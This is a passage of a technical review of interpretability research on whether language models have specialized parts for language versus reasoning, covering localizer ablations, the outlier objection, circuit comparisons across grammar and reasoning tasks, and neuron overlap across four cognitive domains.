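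| Model | Intact | 0.125% language units removed | 1% language units removed | 1% random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Mean of ten models | 73.3 | 61.0 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

Removing language-selective units harms some models much more than others. With 163 units removed, the lowest level tested, Llama-2-7B lost more than 20 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 2, though both have the same number of units. With 1% removed, several models fell almost to 50% on BLiMP, the score for guessing, and could no longer write normal text. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool", but it completed the phrase correctly when a random 1% of units were removed instead.

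This is clear evidence that the selected units matter more than random ones, but not that they matter more for language than for other tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't find the dissociation seen in the brain, where a person with damaged language areas can still do sums on paper. Removing a model's language units impairs every task posed in words, because the model can't process its input. The nearest equivalent to sums on paper would be a task without words. The language units respond less to equations and code, so if they specialize in language, a model without them should still be able to continue an equation or a program.

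Within GLUE, performance fell sharply on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a review is positive, but fell less on two tasks that test inference between sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tasks may rely more on other units. Because all of these tasks use written language, the contrast provides little evidence about abilities outside it. A test of selectivity needs a much wider range of tasks, such as the 46 from four cognitive domains that Han and colleagues used.

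### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues argue that the ablation results may have nothing to do with language. In many transformers, a few units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Hanna and colleagues expect a method based on activation differences to select these outliers because they are so large. Models also depend heavily on them. Storing their values less precisely is enough to damage a model badly, and the ablation set the selected units to zero. If the supposed language network contained such outliers, removing it would break the model whatever those units did.

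Using random units as the control doesn't rule this out. Suppose 100 of a model's 131,072 units are outliers. A random set of 163 units would contain about 0.12 outliers on average, so most random sets would contain none. Ablating a language set that happened to include ten would do far more damage, even if its other 153 units did nothing.

Results from Gemma-2B hint that such fragile units exist. Removing a random 0.5% of its units lowered its average score by less than 1 point, but removing a random 1% lowered it by more than 9. The larger random sets may have included a few units the model can't do without. Those units would be outside the top 1% for language, because the researchers drew the random units from the rest.

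AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by t-value, which weakens the first step of the objection. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by the same number doesn't change t, so large activations alone give a unit no advantage in the ranking. The unit from the earlier example had means of 1.2 and 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An outlier 20 times as large would have means of 24 and 20 and a standard deviation of 10, and its t-value would still be about 4.4. An outlier can still rank high if its values are unusually steady, or if it really does respond differently to sentences and non-words. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 10, for example, its t-value would be about 22.

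Researchers could control for activation size directly by ablating, for each language unit, an unselected unit from the same layer with a similar average activation. If this did as much damage as ablating the language units, activation size would explain the result. If it did much less, the outlier objection would fail. Researchers could also exclude the outliers from the language set and test whether ablating the rest still impairs language. Replacing activations with their mean instead of zero would disturb the model less, since an outlier with a typical value of 24 would stay near 24.

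AlKhamissi and colleagues report only the comparison with random units. Two later groups ran checks relevant to the objection, but they used localizers for grammar, reasoning and social tasks, so their results don't settle it for the contrast between sentences and non-words. Hanna and colleagues prefer to compare the circuits behind grammar and reasoning tasks, because a circuit must also be sufficient for its task.

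Even if the objection is correct, it affects only the ablations. The units' responses to jabberwocky, equations and code were measured without removing any units, and so was the match with brain recordings. The models therefore contain units that respond selectively to language. This is the least demanding sense of specialization, and it arose without a training penalty on distance or activity.

It is a little surprising that single units are selective for language, since the architecture gives no reason for a single coordinate of the residual stream to have its own meaning. However, outlier coordinates show that trained models use some coordinates very differently from others. A unit is still not a separate component like a head or a neuron, and setting it to zero removes a small part of the output of many heads and neurons at once.

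### Units that respond to grammatical errors

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used the localizer to look for units that respond to specific grammatical phenomena rather than to language as a whole. They compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical versions for each of the 67 phenomena in BLiMP, such as subject-verb agreement or the correct use of "any" and "ever". In each of seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they again selected the top 1% of units by t-value.

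To test whether the selection was reliable, Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the 1,000 sentence pairs for each phenomenon in half and used each half separately to select units. The two sets shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected by chance.

They then repeated the procedure using only the grammatical sentences, with half of them labelled "ungrammatical" at random. If the method picked outliers because of their size or variability, it would pick the same ones from both halves of the data even with meaningless labels. The overlap between the two selections was 1.03%, almost exactly chance. Outliers therefore aren't selected for their size or variability alone, at least when the contrast is grammatical. An outlier with a real but incidental response to errors could still be selected.

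For the ablations, they selected units using half of the sentence pairs, set those units to zero, and measured accuracy on the other half. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across all models and phenomena.

| Share of units removed | Grammar units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.3 points | 1.0 point |
| 1% | 7.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 5% | 15.2 points | 12.7 points |

Removing the grammar units had a larger effect than removing random ones at every level, but the difference nearly disappeared at 5%, because removing that many units disrupts the model whichever ones they are. The effect of removing 1% varied widely between models. It was 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B but only 0.8 in DeepSeek-7B, where the results for individual phenomena were inconsistent.

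The grammar units still mattered more than random ones when mean ablation replaced zero ablation. This is the best available answer to the other half of Hanna and colleagues' objection, that zeroing units breaks the model, but the result covers only grammar units, not the language network.

Mistral-7B was in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. Removing the 1% of units that best distinguish sentences from non-words lowered its BLiMP accuracy by 21.6 points. Removing the 1% that respond most to a given grammatical error lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by 12.7 points on average. Removing units chosen with a crude contrast therefore harmed grammar more than removing units chosen for grammar. The language units may perform more basic processing that all grammar depends on, or removing them may disrupt the model more generally, as Hanna and colleagues suspect.

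Kryvosheieva and colleagues also asked whether different phenomena share units. The clearest case of sharing was agreement, where two words must match, as in "these cats" or "she sees herself". The table shows the average overlap between the units for two phenomena.

| Type of agreement | Same type | Other types of agreement | Other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
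| Subject and verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Pronoun and antecedent | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

They conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for language models, but one of their controls makes this a little less certain. They replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with other words of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to this swap overlapped by 13.3% with the agreement units, less than different types of agreement overlap with each other but more than agreement overlaps with other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to wording changes in general.

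In Gemma, the only model used for this comparison, agreement units also overlapped across languages. English and Russian shared 10.0% of them on average, and English and Chinese shared 2.2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.46.

Apart from the agreement phenomena, most phenomena had largely separate sets of units. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, and the most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take this as evidence against general-purpose grammar units. The human language network, by contrast, seems to respond to all kinds of grammar and to word meaning without separating them. The two findings are hard to compare directly because the tests differ. A unit that analyses grammar in every sentence, correct or not, would respond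 equally to both sentences in a pair, so a search for units that respond differently to errors would miss it.

As with the language units, the comparison with random units doesn't show that removing the units for one phenomenon impairs that phenomenon more than the others.

### Localizers for reasoning and social understanding

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for counterparts in language models to two other brain networks that researchers find with localizers. The multiple demand network becomes more active when almost any kind of task gets harder. To find similar units, they compared responses to 100 hard sums, which used numbers between 100 and 200, and 100 easy sums, which used numbers up to 20. The theory of mind network responds when people think about what others believe. Its localizer compares responses to 10 stories about a person with a false belief and 10 stories about an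 out-of-date photograph, map or text, which also contain false information but don't involve a mind.

The researchers removed the top 1% of units for each contrast and tested the models on about 4,900 multiple-choice maths questions and 620 short stories about where a character thinks an object is. By their count, three of the ten models had specialized reasoning units and four had specialized social units.

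Even some of these cases are doubtful. If the reasoning units worked like the multiple demand network, removing them should lower accuracy most on hard questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues count Phi-3.5-mini among the models with this pattern, but in their published scores it lost 14 points on the easiest questions and less than 5 on the hardest. Two of the ten models scored within about 3 points of the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose.

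The results for social units were just as uneven. The table shows accuracy on the stories in which a character has a false belief.

| Model | Intact | Social units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 76.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8% | 77.1% | 46.9% |

In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating random units had a far larger effect than ablating the supposed social ones. In Phi, both ablations caused the same large drop, but ablating the social units also raised accuracy on true-belief stories from 86% to 98%. Phi may have started to name the object's real location every time, which is correct only when the character knows where the object is.

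The small number of stories is one likely cause of the uneven results. With 10 stories in each condition, about 1% of units would have a t-value above 2.55 by chance, even if none were related to beliefs. In a model with 131,072 units, that is about 1,310, as many as there are in the top 1%. A real social unit would need a strong and consistent response to stand out from these.

### A test with stricter controls

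In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the search on a larger scale. They used the same two localizers on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, all with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They zeroed three sets of units in turn: the 1% with the highest t-values, the 1% with the lowest, and a random 1%, drawn 15 times. They then tested the models on three benchmarks of false-belief questions and three of mathematical or visual reasoning.

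Removing the top units didn't lower accuracy significantly more than removing the other sets on any benchmark. On the maths questions, removing the units with the lowest t-values reduced accuracy significantly more than removing either the top units or random ones. Jamaa and colleagues also tested the social benchmarks with the arithmetic localizer's units removed. This reduced accuracy on all three more than removing the social localizer's units did, the opposite of what one would expect if the two kinds of task relied on separate networks.

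Jamaa and colleagues describe the units with the lowest t-values as the least active, and find it unexpected that they matter. But a very low t-value means that a unit responds reliably more to the control condition, not that it is inactive. In the arithmetic test, a unit with a t-value of −8 is more active for easy sums than for hard ones, and a model may well need such units to answer maths questions. A unit that responds similarly to both conditions has a t-value near zero, so ablating units from the middle of the ranking would be a better neutral control.

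The comparison with random units doesn't have this problem, and it is enough to cast doubt on these two localizers. That doubt doesn't extend to the language localizer, which uses 480 inputs and a much starker contrast and beat random units in all ten models. Language models may also still have specialized parts for reasoning or social understanding, since such parts may use combinations of coordinates, which a search through single units can miss. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied stimuli and looking inside the layers as well as at their outputs.

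### More stories and more kinds of social reasoning

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, followed the suggestion to use better stimuli. They asked whether language models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In humans, the two seem to rely partly on the same brain areas.

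Tsvilodub and colleagues built four localizers from material that had already worked in brain studies. One used stories about false beliefs, one the intentions behind what people say, one economic games that involve trust, and one moral judgements that depend on intent. They had GPT-5 write 100 new items for every condition, ten times as many as in the earlier social localizer. With this larger set, they report finding causal evidence for units that support theory of mind. This makes it more likely that the earlier failures came from weak localizers than from a lack of such units.

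Tsvilodub and colleagues also compared the performance of 48 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 theory of mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Larger models are better at most things, so this correlation alone is weak evidence of a specific link between the two abilities. But after controlling for model size and training type, accuracy on theory of mind still predicted accuracy on pragmatics better than general language ability did.

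Such a link between scores could arise without shared parts, for example if the same training text teaches both skills. Tsvilodub and colleagues consider the link together with their ablation experiments and call the overall evidence for shared mechanisms suggestive. If they are right, these models have units that specialize in social reasoning broadly, not just in theory of mind or pragmatics. Those units would still be functionally specialized, but removing them would impair both abilities, so the two would not be separable.

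## Whether grammar and reasoning tasks use separate circuits

Localizers haven't shown that language models separate language from reasoning as the brain does. Another approach is to trace which parts a model uses for each of several grammar and reasoning tasks, then compare those parts.

### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is getting the form of a language right. In English, this includes knowing that "blick" could be a word but "bnick" could not, and that "a days" is wrong although "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional competence is using language to achieve things in the world, which also takes abilities that aren't specific to language, such as logical and mathematical reasoning, knowledge of the world,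 social reasoning, and situation modelling (keeping track of people, objects and events as a story or conversation unfolds). Knowing what words mean and how their meanings combine is part of formal competence, while general knowledge about the things words refer to is part of functional competence.

The distinction comes from neuroscience. Some people lose their language but keep their other abilities. People with semantic dementia can still speak but may not know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when the test uses only pictures. Together, these cases are close to a double dissociation between language and knowledge of the world.

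Mahowald and colleagues noticed a similar gap in language models. Models trained to predict the next word had nearly mastered English grammar but reasoned inconsistently. GPT-4, for instance, did arithmetic well with small numbers but poorly with large ones. More training text improved grammar drastically, but it improved functional abilities such as reasoning less consistently. Because the brain handles grammar and reasoning with separate mechanisms, they suggested that models would need to do the same to succeed at real-life language use. Designers could build in the separation, for example by connecting a language model to a calculator, or it could emerge during training. Mahowald and colleagues accepted that a system without modules could, in theory, behave the same way.

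The disanalogy argument rejects this kind of inference. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects to an earlier step. It argues that the formal-functional distinction needs more justification, and that separate mechanisms in the brain wouldn't show that language and thought develop as separate things. The gap between models' performance on grammar and reasoning has also narrowed, since intensive further training has markedly improved their reasoning. But researchers can test whether models have separate circuits for the two without accepting the argument that they need them.

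### How to find a circuit

Hanna and colleagues (*Computational Linguistics*, 2026) tested whether the division has emerged in ordinary models. They compared circuits instead of using a localizer, which they suspect picks out fragile outlier units. They treated each model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the feed-forward layers and the output, with an edge from every node to every later one.

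Each task has a clean input s, a corrupted input s′ with a different correct answer, and a performance metric m. For subject-verb agreement, the clean input might be "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet". The metric is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones.

To test a candidate circuit C, the researchers run the model on the clean input but let every edge outside C carry its value from the corrupted input. The input to a node v is then

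v_in = Σ_(edges in C) z_u + Σ_(edges not in C) z′_u

where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of an earlier node u on the clean and corrupted inputs. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that it recovers:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m_C is the metric with only the circuit's edges clean, m_∅ is the metric with everything corrupted, and m is the metric for the intact model.

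Finding good candidates is harder, because corrupting the edges one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each edge. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

effect of edge (u, v) ≈ (z′_u − z_u) · ∇m

The gradient ∇m measures how quickly the metric changes as the input to v changes. The estimate needs only two forward runs and one backward run, but it is often inaccurate because it uses the gradient only at the clean input. Hanna and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

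A toy version of the agreement task shows why this matters. Suppose that only three edges affect the choice of verb, and that the metric is a simple score in favour of "are":

m = min(a, 3) + b + c − 2

Edge a carries the number of the subject, but the part that receives it stops responding above 3.

| Edge | Clean value | Corrupted value | True effect of corrupting it | Estimate from the clean gradient | Estimate from the averaged gradient |
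|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| b | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| c | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At the clean input, a small change in *a* has no effect, so the simple estimate misses the most important edge. As *a* goes from 5 to 0, the gradient is 0 for the first two-fifths of the way and 1 for the rest. Its average is 0.6, and 0.6 × (−5) gives the correct effect of −3.

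The last step is to add edges in order of their estimated effect until faithfulness reaches 85%. The toy model scores 2.2 on the clean input and −2 on the corrupted one. With only edge a clean, the score is 1, which recovers 3 points of the 4.2-point difference, so faithfulness is 71%. Adding b raises it to 95%, so the circuit consists of a and b. With the simple estimates, a would have been added last, so the circuit would have included all three edges.

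Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute size of their effect, so a circuit can include edges that work against the right answer. Each circuit is the shortest list of top-ranked edges that passes the threshold, which isn't necessarily the smallest possible circuit.

### Ten tasks in five models

Hanna and colleagues chose five formal and five functional tasks, and used 500 examples of each to find its circuit.

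| Task | Type | Example input | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Formal | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" |
| Pronoun agreement | Formal | "The heroine went home because" | "she" |
| Negative polarity | Formal | "The customer that the managers liked has" | "never", not "ever" |
| Word categories | Formal | "Roses are a type of" | "flower" |
| Plurals of invented words | Formal | "First, there was one trult. Now there are two" | "trults" |
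| Indirect object | Functional | Mary and John go to a store, and John gives milk to | "Mary" |
| Entity tracking | Functional | A list of objects in boxes, then "Box F contains the" | "apple" |
| Coloured objects | Functional | A list of coloured objects, then a question about the textbook | "orange" |
| Later year | Functional | "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" | 43 or higher |
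| Capitals | Functional | "France, whose capital," | "Paris" |

They also studied the reverse of the last task, naming the country for a given capital. They left out phonology because a text-only model can't show it, and social reasoning because their models did it poorly.

The five models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. They had 2 to 8 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. Most performed well on most tasks, but accuracy on the indirect-object task ranged from 55% to 79%, and OLMo scored only 42% on entity tracking.

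### Few shared edges

The circuits were small. On average, the subject-verb agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's edges, and the coloured-objects circuit contained 3.00%. If models had something like the brain's language network, the formal circuits would share many edges with one another and few with the functional circuits. Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by intersection over union, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either.

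The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. If each circuit had 1,000 edges, two formal circuits would typically share about 260 edges, and a formal and a functional circuit about 200. Nearly all overlaps are well above chance, since two random circuits with 2% of the edges each would have an overlap of about 0.01. But grammar circuits overlap only slightly more with each other than with reasoning circuits, so the grammar tasks have no clear network in common.

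Differences in circuit size lower some of the overlap figures. The agreement circuit is less than a quarter as large as the coloured-objects circuit, so their overlap couldn't exceed 0.24 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. But size doesn't explain the general pattern, because both groups contain large and small circuits.

A few tasks shared more of their circuits. The two versions of the capitals task had an overlap of 0.43. The indirect-object, entity-tracking and coloured-object circuits had an average overlap of 0.27, which Hanna and colleagues attribute to situation modelling. The overlap could also come from a shared operation, since all three tasks can be solved by copying the right word from the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that name mover heads in GPT-2 small do this copying in the indirect-object task. Results from the "echo" task, where the model repeats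 the last of four random tokens and has no situation to model, are consistent with this explanation. The circuit for this task overlapped slightly more with these three circuits than with most others.

The functional tasks are written in English, so their circuits might contain the grammar circuits. To check, Hanna and colleagues measured what share of each circuit's edges also appeared in another circuit. Functional circuits covered the small grammar circuits well, but didn't contain the formal circuits in general. Echo and a plain arithmetic task, with sums such as "25 + 3 =", provided a second check because neither involves ordinary language. Their circuits still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal ones, so shared wording can't be the main reason for the overlap.

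Every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward layers, and most of the edges common to all circuits connected one feed-forward layer to another. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone" (an MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a feed-forward layer) and conclude that it accounts for most of the overlap. Yet when they excluded it, the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10, so the circuits must also share a fair proportion of their other edges. Treating each feed-forward layer as a single node may also hide some specialization, because two tasks could use different neurons in the same layer.

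The absence of a common grammar network is weaker evidence against a language network than it appears. The localizer compares language with non-words, so it picks out areas that process language of any kind. The agreement task compares two correct sentences, and patching detects only what differs between them. A transformer could therefore have general machinery for processing sentences that doesn't show up in any grammar circuit.

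### Running one task's circuit on another

Overlap counts every edge equally, even one that barely matters to the task. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured cross-task faithfulness, the share of the model's performance on one task that another task's circuit recovers.

A circuit found for one formal (grammar) task recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, and the median between two functional tasks was 14%. Between tasks of different types, it was only 1% in one direction and 5% in the other. This shows a formal-functional divide, but a modest one, since every circuit recovers at least 85% of the model's performance on its own task.

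The divide between formal and functional tasks is clearer when tasks are compared by how well each circuit performs them. Hanna and colleagues tested every circuit on every task, then grouped tasks that had similar scores across the circuits. All five formal tasks fell into one group, the two capitals tasks into a second, and the other four functional tasks into a third. Grouping the tasks by how much their circuits overlapped had instead put word categories with the three copying tasks, and the later-year task with three of the grammar tasks.

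They then repeated the analysis with circuits made of whole components (heads and feed-forward layers) or single coordinates of the components' outputs. Overlap did not reveal a common grammar network in either case, but cross-task faithfulness separated grammar from reasoning tasks more clearly than it had for edges. With whole components, the circuits for agreement and negative polarity worked on each other's tasks, and worked relatively well on pronouns and invented plurals. Those circuits were much larger, averaging about 25% of the model.

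A circuit can perform fairly well on another circuit's task even if the two share few edges, as long as the shared edges are important to that task. Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 10, for an overlap of 10/190, or about 0.05. If those 10 edges account for 60% of the second task's performance, and the edges' effects simply add up, the first circuit will recover about 60% of the performance on that task. Two other circuits might share 60 edges, for an overlap of 0.43, but recover almost none of each other's performance because all 60 are minor. Something like this may explain why the three copying tasks formed a distinct group by overlap but a much less distinct one by cross-task faithfulness.

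Different edges could also carry the same information. GPT-2's backup name movers show that a model can have several routes to the same answer, and ranking edges by effect might pick out one route for one task and a different route for another. Hanna and colleagues' results don't show how often this happens.

Cross-task faithfulness can also overstate how similar two circuits are, because a circuit from another task may score well partly by leaving out any edges that work against the right answer. The results might change with a threshold other than 85%, and five tasks of each type is a small sample. Han and colleagues later found a clearer separation when they compared individual neurons across 46 tasks.

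### Similar functions without a shared location

The two measures give different results because they test different ideas of a module. Overlap tests whether the same parts do all the grammar tasks, as a single language network would, while cross-task faithfulness tests whether the parts for one task are useful for another. Hanna and colleagues regard both as valid, and they say the formal tasks are united by what their circuits can do rather than by which edges or components those circuits contain.

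The grammar circuits are better described as a set of small circuits with related functions than as a functional module, because no single group of parts serves all five tasks.

The grammar circuits also don't meet the stricter standard of separability, because they all run through the same feed-forward layers as the reasoning circuits, and removing those layers would damage both. Low cross-task faithfulness doesn't show that the model could still do one type of task after damage to the other's circuits, since a circuit can be insufficient for a task and still contain parts the task needs.

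Mahowald and colleagues' proposal also looks less compelling for simple tasks. Four of the five models answered at least 88% of the coloured-object questions correctly, and all five named at least 93% of capitals, even though the overlap between their circuits showed no distinct grammar network. Harder reasoning may benefit from a clearer separation between grammar and reasoning, but the circuit method works best on tasks that a model already does well and can answer with a single token.

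## Neuron overlap across 46 tasks in four cognitive domains

Hanna and colleagues put factual recall, copying and number tasks into one functional group and treated each feed-forward layer as a single part. Han and colleagues instead split reasoning into three domains, each of which neuroscientists link to a different brain network, and examined individual neurons inside the feed-forward layers. They wanted to know whether tasks that rely on the same network in people also rely on the same neurons in a language model.

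| Domain | Tasks | Brain network | Example pair | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | Language | "The keys on the table" / "The key on the table" | "are" / "is" |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | Multiple demand | "132 - 129 =" / "130 - 129 =" | 3 / 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Intuitive physics | A hollow rubber duck in a bath / a heavy iron chain in a pool | "floats" / "sinks" |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Theory of mind | "Ali just won the competition" / "Ali just lost the competition" | "joyful" / "sad" |

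The formal domain has nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks and seven tasks on computer code, sorting and number sequences. The physical tasks include judging whether something will dissolve, bounce or topple. The social tasks concern emotions, beliefs, relationships and norms.

Each task consists of 204 to 2,664 minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two prompts of the same length that differ in one respect and have different correct answers. The six models are instruction-tuned, have 24 to 123 billion parameters, and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families.

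Han and colleagues used only the pairs for which a model got both prompts right, so the results describe how the models work when they succeed. For each model, the researchers also kept only the tasks on which it got both prompts right at least 60% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. Qwen2.5-72B met this threshold on all 46 tasks and OLMo-2-32B on 35.

Han and colleagues ranked the neurons using attribution patching at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer. For each task, they kept the neurons that contributed most to the right answer, up to 0.1% of the model's feed-forward neurons. This limit was 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

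### How many neurons two tasks share

The Jaccard index measures the overlap and is the same as the intersection over union that Hanna and colleagues used. It averaged 12.9% for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for pairs in different domains.

These percentages understate how many neurons two tasks share. If each task has n selected neurons and s of them are in both sets, the union contains 2n − s neurons, so

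J = s / (2n − s), and therefore s/n = 2J / (1 + J)

An overlap of 12.9% thus means that two tasks share about 23% of their selected neurons, and 3.0% means about 6%. Both are slight overestimates because they come from applying the formula to averages. Two random sets would share 0.1%.

Mistral-Small-24B has 40 layers of 32,768 neurons, so each task's set contains 1,311. Two tasks in the same domain share about 262 neurons (11.1% overlap), and two tasks in different domains share about 81 (3.2% overlap). Two random sets of the same size would share one or two.

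The domains use different but partly overlapping sets of neurons. Even within a domain, less than a quarter of the neurons selected for one task are also selected for another. The table gives the overlap for each domain and the share of neurons it implies.

| Domain | Overlap within | Overlap with other domains | Neurons shared within | Neurons shared with other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 25% | 6% |
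| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 18% | 2% |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 23% | 9% |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 16% | 6% |

Language overlaps less with the other three domains than they do with one another. These figures and the number of tasks in each domain imply an average overlap of about 4.4% between two reasoning tasks from different domains, more than four times the average between a language task and a reasoning task.

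Most of the selected neurons are in the middle and later layers, which contain neurons from all four domains. Only the language domain has many in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that the early layers parse the text and that later neurons are used to reason about the result.

### Clusters that match the domains

Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by neuron overlap alone, without using the domain labels, and compared the resulting clusters with the four domains. They used the adjusted Rand index, which starts from the share of task pairs on which two groupings agree. Two groupings agree on a pair if both put the tasks together or both keep them apart. The index then corrects for chance:

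adjusted index = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The result was 0.78. If the four clusters had the same sizes as the four domains, the two groupings would agree on about 60% of the 1,035 task pairs by chance, and an index of 0.78 would mean they agreed on about 91%.

The clusters closely match the four domains, but Han and colleagues set the number of clusters to four. The result shows that the tasks group by domain when divided into four clusters, but it doesn't show that they naturally form four groups.

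The pattern of overlap was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. In every model, within-domain overlap was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high as cross-domain overlap.

### What happens at other cutoffs

The 0.1% cutoff is arbitrary, so Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with three others. The overlaps in the table are averages over all six models. The accuracy losses come from ablations in Qwen2.5-32B alone, with each domain weighted equally.

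| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within | Overlap across | Ratio | Accuracy loss within | Accuracy loss across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The difference between the domains is significant at every cutoff, but it shrinks as the sets grow. Chance explains some of this, because larger sets overlap more at random. But two random sets of 5% of the neurons would have an overlap of only 2.6%, compared with 10.2% for tasks from different domains. The most important neurons for a task are fairly specific to its domain, while the many neurons with smaller effects contribute to several domains.

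Nobody has shown that the top 0.1% of neurons are enough to perform a task. If a task also needs a large share of the top 5%, the full set of neurons it uses overlaps much more with those of other domains than the headline figures suggest, which makes the task harder to separate from them.

### Removing the neurons

Attribution patching only estimates a neuron's effect, so Han and colleagues also ran ablations. For each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, they took the top 0.1% of neurons for a source task and patched them while the model performed a target task. For example, with subject-verb agreement as the source and addition as the target, they ran the model on one sum and set the agreement neurons to their values from the sum it was paired with. They didn't test a task with its own neurons, since a large effect would be expected.

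Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the source and target were in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

| Domain | Its neurons patched, loss on its other tasks | Its neurons patched, loss in other domains | Other domains' neurons patched, loss on its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 32.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
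| Physical | 16.0 points | 4.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Social | 7.9 points | 2.0 points | 3.7 points |

The average within-domain loss of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has the largest losses and, with 20 tasks, accounts for 190 of the 290 within-domain task pairs. If each domain counts equally, the average is about 19 points, which is still about 8 times the cross-domain loss.

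The evidence for specialization is strongest for language. Patching the language neurons hurts performance on language tasks and barely affects reasoning, while patching the neurons for the other domains barely affects language. This is a double dissociation across many tasks, which AlKhamissi and colleagues did not find with their localizer. Formal reasoning also shows a double dissociation, as does physical reasoning, though less cleanly.

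Social reasoning does not clearly meet this standard. Social tasks lost 7.9 points when Han and colleagues patched neurons for other social tasks and 3.7 points when they patched neurons for other domains. Neither comparison for this domain was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15). The localizer studies of social reasoning also gave uneven results, although they searched for selective units, not neurons.

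### How much the models need these neurons

The size of these losses depends heavily on the type of ablation. Patching pushes the model towards the wrong answer, while mean and zero ablation only remove information. Han and colleagues compared all three in Qwen2.5-32B, and the table shows the loss on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Patched | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
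| Formal | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

Misleading values in the selected neurons can thus harm the model's performance much more than removing their information does. Without that information, the model still gets most answers right, presumably because other neurons and attention heads carry similar information. For physical and social reasoning, the losses from mean ablation are under 2 points.

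The milder ablations do settle whether the cross-domain losses for language were tiny only because of the patching method. The language neurons might parse a word problem so that other neurons can solve it. Patching them would then change almost nothing, because both prompts have the same grammar, even if the model could not solve the problem without them.

Mean and zero ablation would expose such a dependence. With either method, removing the language neurons lowered performance by at most 0.7 points in the other domains and by 6 to 9 points in language. The dissociation is therefore real for the top 0.1% of neurons, at least in this model.

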